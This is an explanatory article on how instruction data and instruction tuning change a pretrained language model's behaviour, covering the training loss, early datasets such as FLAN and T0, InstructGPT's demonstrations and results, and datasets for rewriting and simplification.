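# How instruction data changes what a pretrained language model does

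## What does a pretrained model do with an instruction, and what is instruction data?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which is called pretraining. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of document but does not reliably do what someone asks. Developers usually fix this with instruction data, a collection of demonstrations that each pair a request with the answer the model should learn to give. Further training on these demonstrations, called instruction tuning, produces a model that summarises a report or simplifies a paragraph when asked. Because the collections are tiny compared with the pretraining text, researchers disagree about whether they teach the model new abilities or mostly bring out abilities it gained in pretraining.

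A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually comes next in a document becomes slightly more probable. To generate text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. Neither process marks one passage as a request and another as the reply.

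What a base model produces after an instruction therefore depends on what tends to follow such a line in ordinary text. "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" might introduce a recipe. It might equally be one request in a list, in which case the most likely next line is another request. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives "Give me a recipe for cake" as the continuation that tuning has to prevent. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) shows a real case. When prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3, then the company's main base model, instead wrote four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, compared this to guessing the pattern of a random web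 page.

None of this is an error in text prediction. Rewording the prompt can also be enough to get the essay or the recipe. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of replacing "Write me a 1000 word essay on", which a user would naturally type, with "This is a 1000 word essay on", which is text that would come just before an essay.

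Hewitt and colleagues measured the gap with a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge (here another language model) prefers one system's answer. Equal quality would give 50%. The base models Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B won 2.4% and 4.7% of comparisons against instruction-tuned versions of themselves. Both models are fairly old, and Hewitt and colleagues point out that developers increasingly mix instruction text into pretraining, so a recent base model may well answer the tiramisu request at the first attempt.

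### A training example from first token to last

Before training, software turns each demonstration into a single sequence of tokens. In the format that Hewitt and colleagues used, the sequence starts with a token for the beginning of the text. Next, a marker opens the user's turn, which contains the instruction, "Give me a recipe for tiramisu." A second marker opens the assistant's turn, which contains the response: "Tiramisu is made by layering coffee-soaked sponge fingers with a cream of mascarpone, eggs and sugar. Chill it overnight and dust it with cocoa before serving." A final token marks the end of the response.

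Many developers reserve special tokens for the markers, because a user might type "User:" in a message and the model should not treat that as a change of speaker. Longer conversations repeat the pattern. Many formats also allow a system message at the start. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* explains that this message holds background such as the date or a standing instruction about style. When the system is in use, the software supplies everything up to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

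A base model already has a token for the end of a document, but a chat system often uses a different one for the end of a turn. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families and found that the two kinds put their stopping probability on different tokens. At the ends of its own answers to mathematics problems, the Qwen3 base model gave the end-of-document token a probability of roughly 0.8 and the token that the tuned model favours about 10⁻¹¹. The 0.8 is somewhat inflated, because many of those answers ended when the model produced that token. Even so, part of what tuning supplied here was a convention about which token marks the end of an answer.

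Their main experiment shows that a model can answer correctly and still fail to stop. They trained the base model on its own outputs, with a tuned model scoring each token. The tuned model gave the old end token low scores, so the base model's probability of producing it fell to near zero, but the new end token did not take its place. Responses then often reached the right answer early and continued with repetitive text until they hit the length limit. In medical report generation, *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) found that models trained without the end token put little probability on stopping where the reference report stopped. Once training counted that token, the probability of stopping peaked clearly at the right place, though weighting the token too heavily could cut reports short.

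### The loss

Training needs a number that measures how far the model is from the demonstration. For an instruction I and a response made of tokens r₁ to r_T, that number is

L = −Σ log p(rₜ | I, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all T response tokens, including the one that ends the turn, and log is the natural logarithm. At each position the software gives the network the instruction and the correct earlier tokens of the response, takes the probability of the correct next token, and adds its negative logarithm to the total. A probability of 1 adds nothing and a probability near 0 adds a great deal.

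Suppose the instruction asks for the capital of France and the response has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and the end-of-turn token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Response token | Probability before training | −log p | Probability after training | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Full stop | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| End of turn | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.8 | 0.223 |
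| **Total** | | **4.605** | | **0.839** |
| **Mean per token** | | **1.535** | | **0.280** |

Multiplying the three starting probabilities gives 0.01, so the untrained model would produce this exact response once in a hundred attempts, and −log 0.01 is again 4.605. After training, the product is 0.432. The same increase in probability lowers the loss more for an unlikely token than for a likely one. Raising the full stop from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.693, while raising "Paris" from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers it by only 0.182. A token with probability 10⁻¹¹, like Qwen3's end-of-turn token, would by itself add about 25.3 to the loss.

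Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but the data and the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, are different. For the OLMo 2 models, according to the RLHF Book, the peak learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in instruction tuning. An exercise in the book trains a small OLMo 2 base model on No Robots, a set of human-written demonstrations. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

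The other difference from pretraining is that the sum leaves out the instruction. The network still processes the instruction, and every probability in the formula depends on it, but the loss does not measure how well the network predicts it. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes this as a mask that multiplies the loss by 1 for tokens in the assistant's answers and by 0 for tokens in the user's messages. The usual reason is that the model should learn to answer questions and doesn't need to learn to write them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that scoring the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts.

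Training only on the response tokens is a sensible convention, but perhaps not the best choice. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that a small weight on the prompt tokens, between 0.01 and 0.5, improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests when the responses in the training data were short. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models, using 35 combinations of prompt weight and response weight for each of 15 pairings of model and dataset. The conventional choice never gave the best average score, and the best combination beat it by 6.55% on average. Some of that margin must be luck, since it compares one conventional run with the best of 35 on the same tests. More surprisingly, training on the prompts alone, with no weight on the answers, also made a base model better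 at following instructions in many cases, which suggests that models can learn something useful from prompts.

### Examples in the prompt, and human feedback

Instruction tuning is one of several ways to get answers out of a base model. Another, in-context learning, does not change the weights. The user writes a few requests with their answers into the prompt and adds the new request at the end, so the model answers it by continuing the pattern. The effect lasts only while the examples remain in the prompt, and it is weaker than the effect of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that evaluators preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human data, to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt 71% of the time.

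Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also changes the weights, and it normally comes after instruction tuning. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. A demonstration supplies the correct token at every position and contains no bad answers, whereas the reward model gives a single score to a whole response that the language model wrote. Post-training is the general name for everything after pretraining, including instruction tuning and RLHF. InstructGPT went through both, so its 71% does not measure the effect of demonstrations alone.

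### Drawing an ability out or putting one in

A capability is elicited if it was already there and a small prompt made it usable, and acquired if it depends on what teaching supplied. For example, two hotel receptionists greet every guest in English, but only one grew up speaking Portuguese. When a note asks staff to address Portuguese guests in their own language, that receptionist starts doing so within the hour, using an elicited capability. The other has never learned Portuguese and needs lessons first, so the capability is acquired. A guest who had heard only the English greetings could not have told which receptionist knew Portuguese. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026), latent and absent abilities can likewise look identical in a model's behaviour before training.

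Instruction data can elicit abilities a pretrained model already has or teach it something new. A demonstration that shortens a newspaper article probably draws on reading and writing skills from pretraining, while one that gives the telephone number of a shop that opened last week contains a fact that pretraining could not have supplied. The loss is the same in both cases. For this reason, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that we cannot determine from a training method's name whether it elicited a capability or created one. We have to check what the demonstrations contain and whether the model could already produce the behaviour in them.

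"The model could not do it before" can therefore mean three things. The model may not have done it by default, as with GPT-3 and the moon landing. It may have needed a good prompt. Ouyang and colleagues say that GPT-3 could answer questions about computer code, but only with more careful prompting than InstructGPT required. Or it may have been unable to do it at all, which is the hardest meaning to define because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce within a finite budget of attempts, search and computation.

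If a behaviour appears once in a thousand attempts, a test that allows one attempt will almost always miss it, but a thousand independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once. If training raises the rate to nine in ten, the test score rises from almost zero to 90%, even though repeated sampling could have found the behaviour before training. A hundred attempts would have had a less than 10% chance of finding it. Where elicitation ends therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed, and Li and Liu accept this. They offer the idea as a diagnostic aid, with no single way to compute it, whereas Donoway and colleagues try to measure in bits how much a model absorbs from its training data.

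In its 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That small share limits how much the training could have taught, but it doesn't show that the training taught nothing, because some information a model lacks, such as a shop's telephone number, takes very little data to convey.

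## What did the first hand-written demonstrations contain, and what did they change?

The earliest large collections of instruction data contained few answers written specifically for them. In 2021 and 2022, research groups wrote instructions for existing datasets that were designed to test language software. OpenAI instead paid contractors to write both requests and answers for InstructGPT. Models from that period are long out of date, but experiments on them gave the first evidence about what demonstrations change and how far those changes extend to tasks outside the data.

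### Old datasets with new instructions

By 2021 researchers had published hundreds of datasets for narrow language tasks. In a typical one, for a task called natural language inference, each row contains two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and a label for whether the first implies the second. To turn these rows into demonstrations, a researcher writes a template with gaps, such as "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" A program fills the gaps from each row and converts the label into "yes", "no" or "maybe". The premise "The ferry leaves at noon" and the hypothesis "The ferry leaves at dawn" become a question with the answer "no". One template can produce thousands of demonstrations.

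In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) did this for 62 datasets, with ten templates for each. Some templates reversed the task so that, for example, the model had to write a film review instead of judging whether one was positive. The group tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters (weights) on the result and called the tuned model FLAN.

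The template about premises comes from T0, a model that Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) describe in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They put out an open call for templates and encouraged contributors to vary their style. For a dataset of paired Quora questions, one contributor wrote as a site administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts. They collected 2,073 templates for 177 datasets and trained T0 on some of them.

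*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors. Its instructions were much more detailed than FLAN's, defining each task in 57 words on average, against about 8, and most came with examples of correct and incorrect answers.

### Testing on tasks left out of training

A model that has trained on film reviews and then classifies more film reviews may have learned only that one task. To find out whether tuning had a more general effect, all three groups left whole types of task out of training. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into twelve clusters and trained a separate model for each cluster they tested, so the model tested on translation had seen no translation demonstrations. Sanh and colleagues trained one main model and left out four types of task, including natural language inference, which they chose because most people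 can do it without having practised it. Wang and colleagues set aside 154 tasks for testing and dropped any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 training tasks for their English experiments.

Tuning helped on the unseen tasks. Given only an instruction, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 also had no examples in its prompt. T0, with about a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters, matched or beat it on 9 of 11 datasets. Wang and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with reference answers. Their tuned model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0 on unseen English tasks, while a comparable untuned model scored 30.2. Copying the answer from an example in the prompt scored 28.5, so the untuned model was hardly doing the tasks. Training directly on the test tasks raised the score to 74.3.

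The results of Wei and colleagues suggest that the tuned models mostly had not learned new translation skills. The table gives scores for overlap with human translations, where higher is better.

| Translation | Base model, no examples | Base model, five examples in prompt | FLAN, instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
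| English to German | 7.7 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| German to English | 20.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| Romanian to English | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 |

Five examples in the prompt were enough to get good translations from the base model, and they cannot have taught it French. Tuning on other tasks brought FLAN to about the same level in five of the six directions, so for translation, tuning seems to have elicited an ability the model already had. The first column may understate the base model's ability, because Wei and colleagues gave it prompts that other researchers had optimised for GPT-3.

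The gain also depended on having instructions in the training data. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same tasks without the instructions, or with only the dataset's name in their place, the models did substantially worse on unseen tasks. Tuning did little for tasks that already looked like ordinary text prediction, such as choosing the best ending for a paragraph. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such datasets. On another dataset of this kind, HellaSwag, Sanh and colleagues raised T0's accuracy from 34% to 58% by removing the instruction from the prompt.

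Wang and colleagues found that performance rose steadily as they multiplied the number of training tasks, but that adding more examples of each task stopped helping after about 64.

The groups got conflicting results for small models. Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes and found that tuning improved performance on unseen tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it at 8 billion and below. They suggested that learning the training tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity. Sanh and colleagues saw gains at 3 billion parameters. They suggested this might be because their base model had first trained by filling in missing stretches of text, or because their templates were more varied, but they tested neither explanation. Wang and colleagues used the same family of base models as T0. Their tuned model with less than a billion parameters scored 48.0, while the untuned model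 with 11 billion scored 30.2. Larger models gained more in their experiments too, so size clearly mattered, but the threshold that Wei and colleagues found was not a general minimum for instruction tuning.

### Requests and answers from contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing them partly by a test of how well they recognised and answered sensitive requests. At first the contractors had to write requests as well as answer them, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions. Customers usually wrote text for a base model to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that stopped at number three.

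Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors for three kinds of prompt:

- **Plain prompts** could set any task, as long as the collection as a whole stayed varied.
- **Few-shot prompts** consisted of an instruction and several questions with their answers.
- **User-based prompts** followed uses that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. To keep the applicants anonymous, another contractor first reduced each application to a vague description.

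One few-shot prompt could supply several training examples. Suppose the instruction is to label the sentiment of a tweet, and the contractor provides five tweets with their labels. Software can then build five training examples, each with one tweet to label and the other four shown with their labels. The dataset therefore contains fewer different instructions than examples, though Ouyang and colleagues do not say how many.

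OpenAI trained a first model on these demonstrations alone and released it to customers in early 2021. Customers sent it real instructions, and contractors wrote answers to some of them. The supervised training set for the published models had 11,295 prompts from contractors and only 1,430 from customers.

The answers were short. Answers to the contractors' own prompts had a median length of 18 tokens and a mean of 38. The prompts themselves had a median length of 324 tokens, probably because so many included worked examples. Answers to customers' prompts had a median of 39 tokens and a mean of 88. All the answers together, including those OpenAI kept back for validation, total about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of five novels.

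Ouyang and colleagues print five contractor-written prompts with their demonstrations. The answer to a request for a sentence containing the word "serendipity" is a single sentence about a lucky meeting. For another prompt, the contractor turned a recipe for stuffed zucchini into a shopping list by naming the ingredients. Given the same prompt, GPT-3 continued the recipe with a baking time. Some answers contain mistakes. A news report put weekly claims for unemployment benefit at 870,000, up from 866,000, but the contractor wrote that they had risen from 860,000. Another prompt was a request to explain the lump people feel when anxious, simply enough for a five-year-old. The answer mentioned the glottis and cortisol, and said that the vagus nerve speeds up the heart, which it actually slows. Apart from this explanation, the answers draw on the prompt or on everyday knowledge and contain little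 that could not have been in a model's pretraining data.

Ouyang and colleagues give a fuller breakdown of what customers asked for. The percentages below describe customers' prompts in the preference dataset, for which contractors ranked several answers from a model. The demonstrations may have had a different mix of prompts. The examples paraphrase prompts that the researchers made up to resemble real ones.

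| Use | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear at the beach |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Say who built the Statue of Liberty |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ways to enjoy a career again |
| Chat | 8.4% | Play a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | Summarise a text for a second-grade pupil |
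| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is |
| Other | 3.5% | Respond to an unclear fragment |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of a supplied story |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

### Which answers people preferred

Contractors compared the models by judging their answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt 71% of the time. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best examples, and the ones used were those that scored highest on a reward model.

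The comparison could still have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written most of the test prompts for earlier versions of it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly. The contractors might also have favoured answers in the style they had taught the model, but a second group, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Neither group had written the customers' prompts, so both had to guess what the customers wanted.

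InstructGPT also added unsupported information less often in closed-domain tasks, such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. GPT-3 did so in 41% of these answers, and InstructGPT in 21%.

Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether converted research datasets would have worked as well. They tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on FLAN's data and on T0's, using about 900,000 examples each time, around 70 times the number of training demonstrations for InstructGPT. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, but InstructGPT had also been trained with RLHF. It is fairer to compare the two models with a GPT-3 trained only on the contractors' demonstrations, and the FLAN and T0 models won 29.8% and 26.8% of those comparisons.

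The likely reason is that the research datasets didn't match what customers asked for. They consist largely of classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically but made up only about 18% of customers' prompts. Generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. On the test by Wang and colleagues, which used tasks from research datasets, the ranking was reversed, with Tk-Instruct scoring 62.0 and InstructGPT 52.1, although InstructGPT had 16 times as many parameters. Each model did better on requests that resembled its training data. T0 scored only 32.3 on the same test, barely above an untuned model, and Wang and colleagues suspect this was because the long definitions they used as instructions were too unlike T0's prompts.

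### What demonstrations did without human feedback

Ouyang and colleagues also evaluated models trained only on the demonstrations. Contractors rated InstructGPT highest, followed by the demonstration-only models, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt, and GPT-3 without them. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the largest demonstration-only model.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
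|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

Demonstrations account for nearly all of the fall in toxicity and most of the improvement in suitability. They did not improve results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, where the whole gain came with RLHF. The demonstration-only models invented less content than InstructGPT, possibly because they had learned to give short answers, which leave less room for invention. InstructGPT's version of the zucchini shopping list, for example, included a pound of beef and eight zucchini, though the recipe gave neither quantity.

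The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because RLHF also used far more customer prompts. The supervised stage used 1,430, while the reward model trained on 26,584 and the reinforcement learning stage used 31,144. Some of RLHF's apparent benefit may come from training on more customer prompts. Human rankings also influenced the demonstration-only models, since the researchers used the reward model's scores to choose which version to keep.

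Those scores also led the researchers to train for longer than the validation loss suggested. After one pass through the demonstrations, the model began to get worse at predicting the validation set's answers, but people preferred the answers it wrote after further passes, so the researchers settled on sixteen. A demonstration shows only one of many acceptable answers, so a model can get worse at predicting that answer word for word while getting better at answering. Even with sixteen passes, supervised training of the largest model took only 0.13% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

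Tuning on demonstrations lowered scores on some reading tests. On DROP, where questions often require counting or arithmetic, the largest model's score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 when the prompt contained no examples. With examples, GPT-3 scored 35.3 and the model tuned only on demonstrations scored 35.9, so the tuned model could evidently still do the task but had changed how it responded by default. On SQuAD, another reading test, examples recovered only part of the loss.

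### Instructions about code and in other languages

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT often followed instructions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, even though code was rare in its training data and at least 96% of the data was in English.

One prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments in French, much as it had responded to the moon-landing request in English, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Another prompt contained a short program and a question about the purpose of one of its lists. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, and InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not fully correct.

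Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the model had generalised the notion of "following instructions". Contractors had demonstrated responses to English requests, and the model responded to other requests in the same way without separate demonstrations for every language and subject. They considered this important because no company could afford to pay people to demonstrate every task.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The researchers chose prompts to illustrate the effect, although they did not select among the outputs, and they did not measure how often it occurred. Their examples come from the full InstructGPT model, so they can't show whether demonstrations alone would have had the same effect. The French and the programming knowledge almost certainly came from pretraining. GPT-3 already answered the question about the program in roughly half of its attempts. The tendency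 to treat the prompt as a request and answer it carried over from the English data.

The English data also affected how InstructGPT responded to instructions in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues report that it often answered in English. When asked for the frog story in Swedish, it wrote mostly in English but left the Swedish word for frog, "groda", untranslated in the middle of sentences.

InstructGPT also tended to accept false assumptions in questions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories about the benefits. The researchers think this happened because few training prompts contained false premises. A request in French needs the same kind of response as one in English, but a question about the benefits of eating socks needs an answer that rejects the premise.

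## How does a model come to simplify, rewrite and brainstorm on request?

A rewrite has to keep the meaning of a text the user supplies, while a brainstorm has to produce material the user does not yet have. Simplification is rewriting that must also make the text easier to read, but collections of instruction data classify it differently. OpenAI counted a summary for a second-grade pupil as summarisation. *CoEdIT* (Raheja, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), which describes a dataset and models for editing text, puts simplification under clarity. *Explore-Instruct* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which built separate data for rewriting and brainstorming, puts it under rewriting.

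The table gives an example of each behaviour. The song and storm surge examples come from CoEdIT's data, with the instructions reworded, and the ladder example is invented.

| | Rewriting | Simplification | Brainstorming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Make this more formal: "omg i love that song im listening to it right now" | Put this more simply: "A storm surge is what forecasters consider a hurricane's most treacherous aspect." | Suggest uses for an old wooden ladder. |
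| Possible base-model continuation | The same sentence again | "Put this more simply:" | "Suggest uses for a cracked flowerpot." |
| Answer in the demonstration | "I love that song and I am listening to it at this moment." | "A storm surge is considered a hurricane's most dangerous aspect." | "Bookshelf, towel rail, bean trellis, plant stand, herb-drying rack." |
| What should stay | The meaning | The meaning | The ladder, and any limits the user set |
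| What should vary | The tone | The vocabulary and sentence structure | The ideas, which should differ from one another |

Researchers have seen continuations like the first two. Raheja and colleagues found that GPT-3 and LLaMA, a base model from Meta, often repeated the input when asked to change a text's style, or continued with something unrelated. *Generative Model for Less-Resourced Language with 1 billion parameters* (2024) reports that Slovene base models sometimes responded to a simplification request with the Slovene for "Simplify the given sentence." That instruction was the most common sentence in the prompt because it appeared in each of several worked examples.

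### Rewriting

Pretraining text consists mostly of finished documents, so it seldom includes a draft next to its revision. In *RewriteLM*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2023) found such pairs in the revision history of Wikipedia, where editors can attach a comment to each change. They extracted passages that differed between consecutive versions of an article, then discarded reversals of vandalism, formatting-only changes and passages of one or two sentences. They used the older passage as the text to rewrite and the newer one as the answer.

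The editors' comments often made poor instructions because some were empty, and in others the editor complained about the old text without saying what to do. Shu and colleagues picked out comments that began with a suitable verb, such as "make the text easier to read", and trained a small language model to write instructions from pairs of passages. The model then wrote a detailed instruction for every pair.

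Wikipedia contains few love letters or sales pitches, so Shu and colleagues used a larger model to broaden the data. This model described what kind of text a passage was, then proposed an edit. For example, it described one passage as a boring sales pitch and proposed making it more engaging. A second model, already instruction-tuned, wrote the new version. Software then removed pairs whose two versions barely differed, and repaired or removed pairs in which one version contained something the other did not support.

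The finished dataset had 24,384 examples, about a quarter of them synthetic. Answers from Wikipedia were on average slightly shorter than the original text, while the synthetic answers were about twice as long.

Simplifying a passage without changing its meaning is harder than it looks. Shu and colleagues illustrate their format with a passage about feeding children that mentions five food groups, including fats and sugars. The "easy to understand" version also lists five groups, but replaces fats and sugars with fruit. It then calls chocolate a fat and sugar food, even though that group is no longer on its list.

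Shu and colleagues tested their models on 1,629 requests paired with human rewrites. The table uses three of their measures. The edit ratio divides the number of word changes by the length of the original. The support score estimates whether the original implies the rewrite, so invented content lowers it. SARI, which runs from 0 to 100, compares the words a system added, kept and deleted with the changes in a human rewrite.

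| Model | Further training | Edit ratio | Support | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 (small) | None | 1.22 | 0.63 | 28.6 |
| Alpaca-PaLM 2 | 52,000 general demonstrations | 0.12 | 0.90 | 38.5 |
| Rewrite-PaLM 2 | 24,384 rewriting demonstrations | 0.25 | 0.93 | 40.9 |
| PaLM (62 billion parameters) | None | 0.31 | 0.25 | 28.2 |
| Flan-PaLM | Many research datasets | 0.12 | 0.58 | 24.5 |
| Rewrite-PaLM | 24,384 rewriting demonstrations | 0.14 | 0.88 | 37.0 |

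The untuned PaLM 2 made more word changes than the original text had words, which suggests that it often wrote something else. General instruction data improved SARI about four-fifths as much as the rewriting data did. But the model tuned on general data edited lightly, and the rewriting data roughly doubled the amount it changed without lowering the support score. So for PaLM 2, much of learning to rewrite was learning to follow the prompt, and the rewriting data mainly affected how much the model edited.

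General data did not always help. Flan-PaLM, tuned on research datasets like those behind FLAN, scored lower on SARI than the untuned PaLM. This fits the earlier finding that evaluators preferred InstructGPT to models tuned on such datasets.

Five language experts also rated 80 of the rewrites from 0 to 2. For following the instruction, Alpaca-PaLM 2 scored 1.49, Rewrite-PaLM 2 scored 1.64 and human writers scored 1.83. For factual accuracy, Alpaca-PaLM 2 scored 1.99 and Rewrite-PaLM 2 scored 1.93, perhaps because a model that changes more of the text has more chances to make a mistake. Shu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to Rewrite-PaLM 2. This raised its score for keeping the content from 1.78 to 1.84 but barely changed its score for following instructions, so most of that ability came from the demonstrations.

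Raheja and colleagues tested separately what a model learns from pairs of texts and what it learns from the instructions attached to them. Their dataset, CoEdIT, contains 82,000 pairs from existing datasets for correcting grammar, joining sentences, simplifying, paraphrasing, and making text more formal or more neutral. Each pair has an instruction drawn at random from several wordings for its task. The researchers trained Flan-T5, which already had general instruction tuning, on this data. They also trained a copy on the same pairs with instructions swapped between tasks, so that a request to fix the grammar might accompany a paraphrase.

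| Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters | Simplification (SARI) | Outputs judged formal | Neutral rewrites identical to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on CoEdIT | 25.5 | 27.8% | 0% |
| Trained with swapped instructions | 36.2 | 48.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained with correct instructions | 42.2 | 98.3% | 48.8% |

Even when trained on the wrong instructions, the model learned a good deal about editing. The right edit can often be inferred from the input, since a sentence that starts with "omg" probably needs to be more formal. But the model needed correct instructions to make the requested change reliably. On 50 inputs, language experts preferred the model trained on correct instructions to OpenAI's much larger editing model 64% of the time and preferred the OpenAI model 10% of the time. They rejected both outputs in 22% of cases.

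### Simplification

*BLESS* (Kew, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compared 44 models on simplifying sentences from Wikipedia, news and medical texts. Each prompt contained three examples, so even the base models had a pattern to follow. The comparison therefore probably understates the difference tuning makes when a user types only an instruction.

The table shows results for Wikipedia sentences. BERTScore uses a language model to measure how similar an output is to human simplifications, and Kew and colleagues use it to estimate how much of the meaning is preserved. The grade level is the US school year estimated by the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses only sentence length and syllables per word.

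| Base model → tuned model | SARI | BERTScore | Grade level |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 → Flan-T5 (11 billion) | 33.2 → 41.8 | 46.6 → 84.1 | 6.9 → 7.3 |
| OPT → OPT-IML (1.3 billion) | 33.0 → 36.0 | 75.6 → 79.7 | 8.6 → 7.7 |
| OPT → OPT-IML (30 billion) | 38.0 → 42.0 | 77.2 → 79.4 | 8.2 → 6.6 |
| BLOOM → BLOOMZ (176 billion) | 39.7 → 37.6 | 76.6 → 82.1 | 7.8 → 8.3 |
| Human simplifications | 45.3 | 78.9 | 6.5 |

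Tuning most clearly improved the larger OPT model. Its sentences became about a grade and a half easier to read, matching the human simplifications, with no sign that it lost more of the meaning than before. BLOOM became more faithful to the original sentences after tuning but simplified them less. Kew and colleagues suspect that the multilingual data used to tune BLOOMZ, the tuned version, was poorly suited to English simplification.

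T5 improved most, but simplification may not have been an unseen task for Flan-T5. Kew and colleagues note that the description of Flan-T5's training data mentions no simplification tasks, but they also list Super-NaturalInstructions, the collection by Wang and colleagues, as part of that data. Wan and colleagues took a simplification task from that collection, and its sentences come from ASSET, the dataset that Kew and colleagues used for their Wikipedia test. Flan-T5 may therefore have been trained on simplification, perhaps with examples closely related to those in the test.

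These measures can be misleading. T5's output had a low grade level before tuning, but judging by its BERTScore, much of it had little to do with the original sentence. Even a fragment or a repeated short word can get a low grade level, because it is very easy to read. When Kew and colleagues checked 300 outputs by hand, they accepted only 35% of the outputs from the models that ranked best on grade level and found invented content in 36% of them. A model can also get a good BERTScore by copying the sentence almost unchanged.

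Copying also explains why Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 general demonstrations, scored so low on ASSET, where an unchanged copy of the input gets a SARI of 20.7. Raheja and colleagues measured 21.8 for LLaMA with 7 billion parameters and 22.0 for Alpaca, so general tuning had hardly changed how that model simplified. GPT-3 scored 34.8, and a later version of InstructGPT scored 44.6. General instruction data was evidently not enough by itself, and the effect of tuning depended on the model, the data and the prompt.

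Training on a specific task reduces copying. *Simplify-This* (Cohen, Bul and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with training on simplification data. Prompted models often scored higher on similarity of meaning but tended to copy the input. The trained models changed sentence structure more, and human judges preferred their output overall.

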